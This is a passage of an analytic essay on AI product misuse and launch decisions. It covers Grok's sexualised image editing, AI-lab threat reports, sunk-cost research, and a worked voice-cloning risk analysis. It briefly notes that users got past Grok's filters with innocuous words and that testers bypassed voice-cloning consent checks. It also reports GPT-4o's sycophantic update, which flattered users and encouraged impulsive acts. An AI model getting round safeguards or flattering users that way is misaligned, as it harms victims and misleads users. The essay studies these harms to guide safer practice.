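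To hear from people who don't use the product, the company needs a public form that doesn't require an account. The form should accept an audio clip or a link, and let a relative report on someone's behalf. These reports should go to the reviewers who handle the most serious flags, because customer support may not know what to do with a complaint from someone who isn't a customer.

### What the threat reports show

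OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on abusers they have caught. These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds abusers, but weaker evidence that it finds them quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those dates don't show when the operations began, so one disrupted in January could have started the previous summer.

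Two cases from Anthropic's 2025 reports suggest how much the time needed to stop misuse can vary. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese espionage campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them. Those ten days don't include the time before it noticed the attack. Another Chinese group used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure.

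Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so the study may underrepresent people caught at their first attempt. The study found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. By then an attacker may already be inside the victim's network, and closing their Claude account won't remove them from it.

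According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 also reached the public only in June, which left little time for people to misuse it or for Anthropic to catch them.

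Bans don't always stop an abuser. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company banned another set of accounts belonging to a Russian propaganda operation it had already written about a year earlier, in October 2024. The operation also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that abusers may use different models at different points in their work. A company that measures repeat offences only on its own product will therefore miss abusers who have moved to another company's.

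An abuser may also keep useful output after a ban. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity on several social networks. Once such code works, its owner can run it without ChatGPT.

### How Grok's image editing got out of control

Elon Musk's company xAI is the clearest example of a company noticing misuse early and acting late. Since spring 2025, people had been able to ask the X account of its chatbot, Grok, to edit a picture, and the account posted the result publicly in the same thread. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users.

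The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that X and xAI told the commissioner that users got around the safeguards with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss".

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 23–24, 2025 | xAI adds the button |
| December 28 | X and xAI learn of the misuse and start investigating; Grok's account posts an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls |
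| December 31 | Musk shares a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and requests surge |
| By January 2, 2026 | A post from Grok's account promises urgent repairs |
| January 8 | X limits image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and xAI blocks requests to that account for sexualised images of real people |
| January 14 | The companies extend the block to other versions of Grok |

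*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports the promise of repairs. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* puts the restriction to paying users one day later, on January 9.

xAI had anticipated that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional sexual deepfake a "low" risk. It didn't consider what would happen if large numbers of users made them. Nor did it assess Grok's account on X separately, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed, since that account showed its pictures to everyone who could see the thread. Vergnolle adds that X's annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

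### The estimate of three million images

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. The tool found 12,995, or 65%. That share implies a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

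Because the sample was large, the sampling error in the main figure is only about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The figure for children is based on far fewer images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes as well as more explicit ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented scenes. The three million figure therefore estimates sexualised images, not victims or illegal pictures. It also leaves out images from the button's first days and any that people made privately in Grok's own app.

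Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson had two AI models examine 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images, most of them from before the surge, contained people in minimal clothing.

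### What each day of delay cost

CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day, or 190 a minute. The 11-day period it covers began after December 28, when X and xAI say they learned of the misuse. By January 2, with six days of the period left, Grok's account had promised urgent repairs. At the average rate, Grok would have made about 1.6 million more sexualised images in those six days.

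The best time to act was in the first days, before image generation surged. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, an increase from about 35,000 a day to nearly 490,000. If the companies had switched image generation off on December 30, two days after they learned of the problem, they would have prevented roughly 95% of the images in CCDH's period.

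Some users would have gone to other tools instead, but probably not most. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Videos and pictures aren't directly comparable, but Grok's output was so much larger that much of the demand was probably new.

The companies noticed the misuse within five days of adding the button, then took more than ten days to introduce effective technical limits. The Canadian commissioner called this response insufficient and untimely. X and xAI disagreed, saying they had immediately begun searching for abusive content, had acted against the users who made it, and were taking all reasonable steps. But staff who delete pictures one at a time can't keep up with a feature that makes hundreds of thousands a day. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. Even if only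 1% of CCDH's three million images were connected to Canada, that would be 30,000 images.

The measures of January 8 seem to have helped. By January 13 and 14, people in minimal clothing appeared in close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled. Because X introduced the payment rule on the same day xAI blocked requests, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Requiring payment reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature, but paying users still need the victim's consent.

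It is also unclear how complete the later block was. The companies told the commissioner that it covered every version of Grok from January 14, but Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still produced sexual content in private. In March, X said that violations had fallen by about half but didn't give the starting number, so the commissioner couldn't tell how many remained. xAI had no reliable way to count the harmful images from its own app, and a team can't show that a repair worked if it couldn't count misuse beforehand.

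### The investigations at the end of 2026

Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation of X on January 12 and continued it after X announced the wider block. In February, it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, then announced an audit of X and Grok on X using its own test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) describes the state of the case on October 14. After X fixed a fault, Ofcom had set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had made no finding and planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it must publish a provisional decision and let X reply before making a final one. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

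The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X should have sent it a risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On December 3, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided.

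In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that both companies had broken privacy law, and he recommended that they suspend the tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they refused and that he had no power to force them. Regulators may make companies more careful next time, but a team can't count on them to stop a harm that grows this fast.

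### What switching the feature off cannot undo

A fast switch is much more useful against some kinds of misuse than others.

| Misuse | What stops at once | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam written one message at a time | New messages | Little, once people have deleted the old ones |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | New recordings | Calls that use saved recordings, and losses that no bank refunds |
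| Sexual images of real people | New images from this tool | Copies, harassment and blackmail |
| Code that attacks a software flaw | Help with new attacks | Attacks with the existing code until everyone installs the repair |

On January 15, a week after the first limits, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 such images remained. Engadget also reports that people could still open images by their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts, so a company that promises to delete a picture has to delete the file as well as the page.

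The problem continued for months. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relays a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website in June. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported lawsuits by people who allege that Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs. The delay also created financial risk for the company. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

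A team can limit the remaining harm by changing how the feature delivers its results. If Grok had shown each edited picture only to the person who asked for it, strangers in the thread wouldn't have seen it, although that person could still have saved and shared it. The audiobook company could hold each new voice's first recordings for a day before allowing downloads, giving its reviewers time to stop some frauds before the fraudster has a file to play.

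When the harm is permanent, the team should switch the feature off as soon as it confirms the first serious case, and investigate while it is off. Under that rule, Grok's image editing would have stopped on December 28, the day its account posted the apology for the picture of the two girls. Honest users would have had to use another photo editor for a while.

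## Does having finished the feature distort the judgement?

A team that has worked on a feature for a year will find it hard to switch the feature off after one serious case, or to delay its release after one bad test. If the tester had cloned a colleague's voice in the first week of the project, the audiobook company might have dropped the idea that afternoon. Two weeks before launch, the risk is the same, but the product is finished. The company may have good reasons to weigh the risk differently now, or it may be biased.

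### What past spending should count for

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. The correct rule is to ignore it and compare only the benefits, costs and harms still to come. Suppose the property website has spent $300,000 on its advertisement tool, needs another $20,000 to launch it, and expects the tool to bring $400,000 of benefit and $500,000 of harm. The $300,000 doesn't count because it is spent whether or not the tool launches, so launching has an expected net loss of $120,000.

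Under the rule, a finished feature and an unfinished one can deserve different answers. Before the website built anything, the full cost was $320,000, so the tool was worth starting only if the expected harm was below $80,000. Now that the website has only $20,000 left to pay, the tool is worth launching if the expected harm is below $380,000. The website can therefore reasonably accept almost five times as much harm as it could at the start. It goes wrong if it accepts more than $380,000 to avoid "wasting" the work, or if it underestimates the harm because it wants to launch.

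*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives Thomas Edison as an example of handling sunk costs well. In the 1880s his lamp factory was running below capacity. Making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to his costs, so he made them and sold them in Europe for less than the full cost of production, although his associates thought this was a very poor idea.

This reasoning is harder to accept when outsiders bear the harm. A team that reviews the risk only after finishing the feature can justify far more harm than one that reviews it first, and the victims gain nothing from the delay. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to exploit this by starting new plants before opponents noticed. The executive said that by the time they challenged the licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A company can avoid the problem by reviewing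 the risk before it builds. It can also refuse to weigh some harms, such as sexual images of real people, against money at all, so that the limit for those harms stays the same however much it has built.

### The experiments

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish. Another group, with no project under way, was asked whether to spend $1 million on such a plane when the same competitor was already in the market. Only 10 of 60 said yes, and the result was the same when the new plane would cost $10 million.

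The difference is very large, but past spending may not explain all of it. Only the students with the nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Some may have reasoned as Edison did, though a plane worse than its rival is a poor buy at any price. In a follow-up, students with the nearly finished project estimated its chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those starting from nothing. If product teams behave similarly, having a nearly finished feature could affect their forecasts as well as their decisions.

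Arkes and Blumer controlled better for future benefits in an experiment with theatre tickets. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less, so everyone held the same tickets but had paid different amounts. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average, while buyers in each discounted group used 3.3. The groups didn't differ significantly over the last five plays. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

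Their ski-trip question is less convincing. Of 61 students, 33 chose a trip they expected to enjoy less, apparently because they had paid $100 for it and $50 for the other. But when both trips were free prizes, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Students may have doubted that they would enjoy the cheaper trip more.

In 1976, Barry Staw tested whether people stick with a failing choice because they made it themselves. Participants imagined choosing which of two product lines should receive extra funding, then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Others saw the results and divided the $20 million after learning that somebody else had made the first choice. Participants gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

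Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original, and found no effect of personal responsibility. Participants gave more money to whichever line was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's responsible participants justified their first choice in writing, which might have strengthened their commitment to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw.

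In many experiments, a project that has used most of its money is also nearly complete, so nobody can tell which of the two affects people's decisions. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied them separately. They asked 582 business students how likely they would be to authorise the next $1 million for an imaginary research project. The average answer rose from 60% when the project was 10% complete to 72% when it was 90% complete. The amount already spent made no significant difference. A second experiment, in which 226 students were told that a competitor already had a better product, gave a clearer result.

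| Already spent | Likelihood of authorising the next $1 million, project 10% complete | Likelihood, project 90% complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

Conlon and Garland suspect that as a project nears its end, finishing it replaces making money as the goal. But people may also have a sound reason to continue, since the next million brings a project much closer to being usable when little work remains. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that completion influences people than that it leads them into mistakes. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) found the same pattern among experienced bank managers, so it isn't limited to students.

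Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 results published between 1976 and 2013. They found clear evidence that sunk costs affect decisions, but the size of the effect depended on whether people were continuing a project or using something they had already paid for. The effect was particularly strong among students and young people, so experiments on students may overstate its influence on a senior product manager.

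Most of this research is about money, whereas a product team has mostly spent effort and may be about to harm other people. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for effort. When the next step was demanding, people were more likely to continue if they had already worked hard. Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019), in *Wronging past rights*, argue that sunk costs also help explain why people persist in immoral acts that are unlikely to achieve anything.

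Being two weeks from launch may well influence the audiobook team more than the year of salaries does. If so, a manager who tells everyone to forget what the company has spent is addressing the weaker influence.

### Dates, rivals and bonuses

A team with no attachment to its work can still feel pressure to launch. If the company has announced a date, missing it will disappoint customers, which is a real drawback of delaying. But the disappointment is often milder than the team expects. Altman publicly named a month for ChatGPT's adult mode, and OpenAI still postponed it twice.

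A rival's launch can also change what a company considers acceptable. Fortune noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI's revised framework dropped that limit and added a clause that lets the company relax its requirements after a competitor's release. Losing customers to a rival is also a future cost, so a team can reasonably count it, but only for the customers it would actually lose.

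Bonuses are different because they reward the person deciding. Suppose a product manager will get $20,000 if the voice feature launches by the end of December. A month's delay would cost the company and its customers $10,000 but prevent $50,000 of fraud, so it is worthwhile, yet the manager would lose the bonus by choosing it. The company could instead pay the bonus when the feature is ready for its risk review, whatever the outcome.

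These pressures can also affect what the decision-maker hears. *The Consequences of Completion* describes three studies and reports a link between a project being close to completion and people being more willing to conceal bad news about it. It would be prudent for red-teamers to send their findings directly to whoever decides on the launch, rather than through the feature's manager.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

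OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a launch in which mostly favourable test results outweighed a few people's unease. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than misuse, but a product team might have to weigh the same kinds of evidence for a feature that could be misused.

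OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of people using the old version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

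The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The speed of this correction is a fair argument for early release. But the users could see the problem for themselves, unlike the parent who receives a call in a cloned voice. A slower rollout would also have exposed fewer of them to it.

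The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then tested whether users liked the result. Similarly, if customers rated the voice feature in a trial, a high rating from a fraudster would count in its favour.

OpenAI doesn't mention past effort as a reason for the launch, so the episode doesn't prove sunk-cost bias. Hindsight may also make the uneasy testers' judgement look better than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

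Even unreliable unease can justify a short delay, though. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy has a one in three chance of being bad. If another week of testing would reveal the fault, waiting is worthwhile when a bad launch would do more than three times as much harm as the week's delay.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and user trials go well. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, an extra trial phase for volunteers. Seventeen months after the withdrawal, OpenAI stopped another finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. That is consistent with the promise, although OpenAI might have stopped it under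 the old process too.

### What might help

The most obvious remedy is to write down, before building the feature, what would make the team stop. The team then has no nearly finished product to protect and would lose little by stopping. The experiments indirectly support doing this early, since people were less willing to continue when little of the project was complete, but they didn't test written criteria.

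Such criteria are only useful if the company sticks to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, readers disagreed about whether commitments of this kind had ever required a company to pause if its rivals carried on. A team should therefore state in its criteria whether a competitor's launch changes them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a separate appendix on competitors.

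Conlon and Garland suggest that a company list, at several stages of a project, what it would lose by withdrawing and what it could salvage. The audiobook company might note that it could use its work on natural pauses and pronunciation for stock voices. Dropping voice cloning would then seem less like wasting a year's work, and the company would estimate its losses more accurately.

Another remedy is to give the launch decision to somebody who didn't build the feature. When the aircraft question was about somebody else's company, 64% of students (37 of 58) would finish the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. A 2022 study on changing who is responsible had mixed results, according to *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

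Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey suggest in *Preference-based escalation* that such uneven results may arise because people who chose a project usually like it, whereas people who inherit one include both supporters and doubters. On this view, a new decision-maker helps mainly by bringing a different preference, so a chief executive gains little by replacing the product manager with an equally enthusiastic colleague. Newcomers may also feel bound by other people's effort. Białek and colleagues mention a study in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into it.

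The company could also require each reviewer to write down a view before hearing the others, and require anyone who overrules an objection to explain why in writing. There is little direct evidence that this improves launch decisions. In OpenAI's case, the decision-makers already knew about the testers' unease, so a written record alone might have changed nothing. The records may be most useful later, when the company can count how often each reviewer's worries came true instead of guessing how much weight to give a vague feeling.

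The team can imagine that another company has just given it the finished feature for free, along with the tester's fake phone message, and ask whether it would launch the feature. This lets the team count the legitimate advantage of having a finished product while ignoring the year it spent building it. Asking "Would we start this today?" is also useful, but taken literally it is too strict, because it counts the cost of building the feature again.

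Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to be enough to avoid the sunk cost effect. Roth and colleagues found no clear sign that economic education reduces it. The ski question may be limited evidence, but Arkes and Blumer gave it to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term. Twenty chose the worse trip, about the same share as among students who had never taken economics.

### Who can stop a launch

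OpenAI's management decides on releases after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group, but a committee of the board can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to the company's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The committee's power matters because the managers who make the first decision are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals.

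An advisory group also needs people to collect the evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its work on catastrophic risks to other groups. Critics feared that this would weaken oversight while the company prepared to go public. Moving the work closer to the product teams could reveal problems earlier, but the assessors could end up reporting to people who want to launch.

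Anthropic's original policy required the company to make one named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. An outside review can embarrass a company into delaying a launch, but the power to request a review is weaker than the power to delay the launch.

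Meta, by contrast, planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks, according to internal documents reported by the US broadcaster NPR in May 2025. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

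An AI reviewer hasn't spent a year on the feature and has no bonus at stake, and it can clear a harmless change in seconds. But it judges the product team's answers, and a team that hasn't thought of impersonation won't mention it. The scheme also depends on sorting the risks correctly. xAI rated the occasional sexual deepfake a "low" risk before Grok made sexualised images in enormous numbers. If only high-risk features go to human reviewers, they may never see a feature whose risk was underrated. A company could have people recheck a random sample of the automatic approvals to find out how often this happens.

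### Reviewers who block too much

Giving the decision to an independent reviewer can replace one bias with another. People will blame the reviewer for a harmful feature that got through, but hardly anybody will notice a useful one that never launched. Suppose a company finishes 100 features a year. Each would bring $200,000 of benefit, but five would also cause $1 million of harm each. The table assumes that the reviewer catches all five.

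| Features blocked | Benefit of the rest | Harm | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 15 | $17 million | $0 | $17 million |
| 40 | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |

The break-even point is 25 blocked features. A reviewer who blocks 15 does a good job, but one who blocks 40 does worse than no reviewer at all, even with a perfect safety record. If the harms were permanent injuries instead of financial losses, the company might reasonably accept many more mistaken blocks.

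A team that has read about sunk costs may also overcorrect. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants showed the usual sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. People can evidently give up too early, so a team's wish to launch isn't proof that launching is wrong.

Companies can hold reviewers accountable both for approving harmful features and for blocking useful ones. Each time reviewers block a feature, they could estimate who loses what, and someone else could check a sample of those decisions as carefully as the company investigates harmful launches. Reviewers also need options between approval and refusal, such as a smaller release or a narrower function. At the audiobook company, one person outside the product team could be accountable both for the parents who lose money and for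 the authors who are still waiting to finish their books.

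## A worked decision: a finished voice-cloning feature

The audiobook company's voice-cloning feature works and is due to launch in two weeks, but it has been used to make a fake message in which a colleague begs a parent for money. Someone outside the product team now has to decide what to release. All numbers about the company are invented, and a real team would need to use its own, but figures attributed to a source below are real.

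### What other companies did with voice cloning

OpenAI has faced nearly the same decision. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a model, first developed in late 2022, that copies a voice from 15 seconds of speech. In September 2023 OpenAI used the model to let ChatGPT speak, but only in voices based on professional actors. Two months later it gave developers six preset voices. Only a small group of partners could make new ones.

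OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) announced that the company would "preview but not widely release" the cloning function. OpenAI said any broad release should include a way to verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the service won't copy. Withholding the feature would also deny people its benefits. In the preview, doctors used audio from a school-project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

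More than a year later, BGR noted that OpenAI still hadn't released Voice Engine. By late 2026, OpenAI was offering cloning to "eligible customers" who apply through its sales team. The speaker must record a set consent statement, the voice sample must match that recording, and an organisation can make at most 20 cloned voices. Any customer of OpenAI's API can instead create a voice from a written description, without a recording of anyone.

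Microsoft has similar rules. Customers must register to use its custom voices, and Microsoft's *Limited Access* allows only certain uses. Microsoft says only customers who work directly with its account teams are eligible, and they may use the service only for the purpose they registered. The speaker must also record a statement, and in one version of the service Microsoft adds watermarks that identify the voice used in a clip.

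These precedents show that access tiers for voice cloning are practical. But OpenAI and Microsoft offer voice cloning mainly to organisations, so they lose less by turning away individuals than a company whose customers are individual authors would.

Other companies have been much less strict. In March 2025, the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, announced in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. Its head of technology policy told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers easily cloned an employee's voice from public audio with four of them (Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). Those four only asked users to confirm, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to copy the voice.

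The other two, Resemble AI and Descript, required a spoken phrase. According to NBC Miami, the researchers easily bypassed Resemble AI's check, while Descript's was somewhat effective because it was hard to fake without a clone from another service. IT Brew described Descript's check as easy to bypass. Both may be right, since a fraudster who already has a clone from elsewhere can pass the check but gains little by doing so. The test covered only six products and is 21 months old, but it is good evidence that a company shouldn't assume its consent check works.

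A weak check may also be a legal risk. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that Speechify, one of the six, has consent steps that verify almost nothing. It argues that presenting an ineffective safeguard as a real one deceives customers. The complaint is a draft, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

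Cloning is also cheap. Speechify's plan with voice cloning starts at $19 a month, according to the complaint. xAI's *Custom Voices* offers US customers outside Illinois up to 30 cloned voices for free. Many fraudsters could therefore clone voices without the audiobook company's feature.

### How much voice fraud there is

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records $893 million in losses that victims reported in 2025 in cases with some connection to AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, and scams that imitate a loved one in distress accounted for just over $5 million.

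The true figure is certainly higher, because many victims don't report fraud and the FBI says many don't realise that AI was involved. Imposter scams of all kinds cost people $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. That is a little under $3,500 for each of more than a million reports. But most of those scams don't involve a relative's cloned voice, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm a voice cloner does.

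### Who would misuse the feature

Brookman's testimony includes real cases that the company can turn into abuse cases.

| Abuser | What happened in a real case | How the company treats the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger after a family's money | A caller who sounded like a woman's grandson said he had been in a car accident and needed $5,000 | Estimates it in money |
| A stranger after a firm's money | The managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 after a call that seemed to come from his boss | Leaves it out of the estimate because it is rare, but remembers that one such loss would equal dozens of family scams |
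| Someone who knows the victim | A school's athletic director reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks | Doesn't put a price on it; lets customers clone only their own voices |

Because of the EU's new ban, the company adds a fourth type of abuser, a customer who makes a colleague's voice perform a sexual scene. It decides that cloned voices will not read explicit passages, whichever option it chooses.

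Warning families won't be enough. One man who fell for a call from a fake nephew told Consumer Reports that he had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. Calls can also do harm when nobody pays. A mother in Minnesota heard what sounded like her daughter crying, and although a tracking app showed that her daughter was at home, the mother was shaken for a long time.

### The expected harm

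The company applies the formula for added harm to an open launch, in which any customer can clone any voice. The four numbers it puts into the formula are invented. It guesses that fraudsters would make 6,000 calls a year with the feature and that 5% of the families would pay, which gives 300 successful scams. It raises the average loss from the $2,000 used in the earlier examples to $3,000 because of the FTC's figures. It also assumes that half the calls would have happened anyway with another tool.

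*6,000 calls × 5% × $3,000 × 50% = $450,000*

The formula leaves out the fright, so the company adds $50 for each of the 3,000 extra calls, or $150,000. That brings the added harm of an open launch to $600,000 a year.

The 300 scams would cost families $900,000, which is 18% of all the distress-scam losses reported to the FBI in 2025. That share is implausible for one small product unless most victims don't report their losses. If only a tenth of losses are reported (another invented number), the share falls to 1.8%, which still seems high. The $600,000 is therefore probably too high for family scams, although a single fraud like the one against the energy company would make up much of the difference.

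### Five options compared

Stock voices go on sale on the planned date under every option, so the table includes only what cloning adds. The company guesses that cloning would be worth $700,000 a year to it and its customers if anyone could copy any voice.

With the second option, customers can clone only their own voices and must pass the live consent check. This keeps 80% of the benefit but excludes authors who want to use a hired narrator's voice and some people who can no longer speak clearly, such as the patient whose doctors used Voice Engine.

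The company estimates a 75% chance that its check works and lets through 10% of the harm, and a 25% chance that the check is weak and lets through 90%. On average, 30% of the harm gets through.

The third option limits cloning to publishers and studios the company has vetted. That keeps 30% of the benefit and allows 5% of the harm, mainly through stolen accounts. The fourth option delays release for eight weeks while outside testers attack the consent check. The company would then offer cloning to all customers if the check works and only to vetted businesses if it doesn't.

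| Option (all figures invented) | Benefit in the first year | Harm | Running cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open launch | $700,000 | $600,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Own voice only, with a live consent check | $560,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 | $330,000 |
| Vetted businesses only | $210,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Eight weeks' delay, then the better of the two options above | $400,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 | $311,000 |
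| Drop cloning | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The delay figures are rounded separately, so they don't add up exactly. The table leaves out the year already spent on the feature because the decision can't change it.

### Which guess decides it

Letting customers clone their own voices is the best option, but it beats delaying the release by only $19,000. To see how fragile this result is, the company changes one guess at a time until a different form of release would be better.

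| Guess | Value used (invented) | Value at which the choice changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added harm of an open launch | $600,000 | Below $243,000, open launch is better; above $1.44 million, vetted businesses only |
| Share of the harm that gets past the consent check | 30% | Above 65%, vetted businesses only |
| Benefit of own-voice cloning | $560,000 | Below $350,000, vetted businesses only |

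The first guess is the hardest to make, and the company can't test it before launch. But if the guess is too high, as the FBI's figure suggests, the error would cost the company little. If the true harm were $200,000, an open launch would be worth $480,000 and the restricted one $450,000, so the company would lose $30,000 a year by being too careful.

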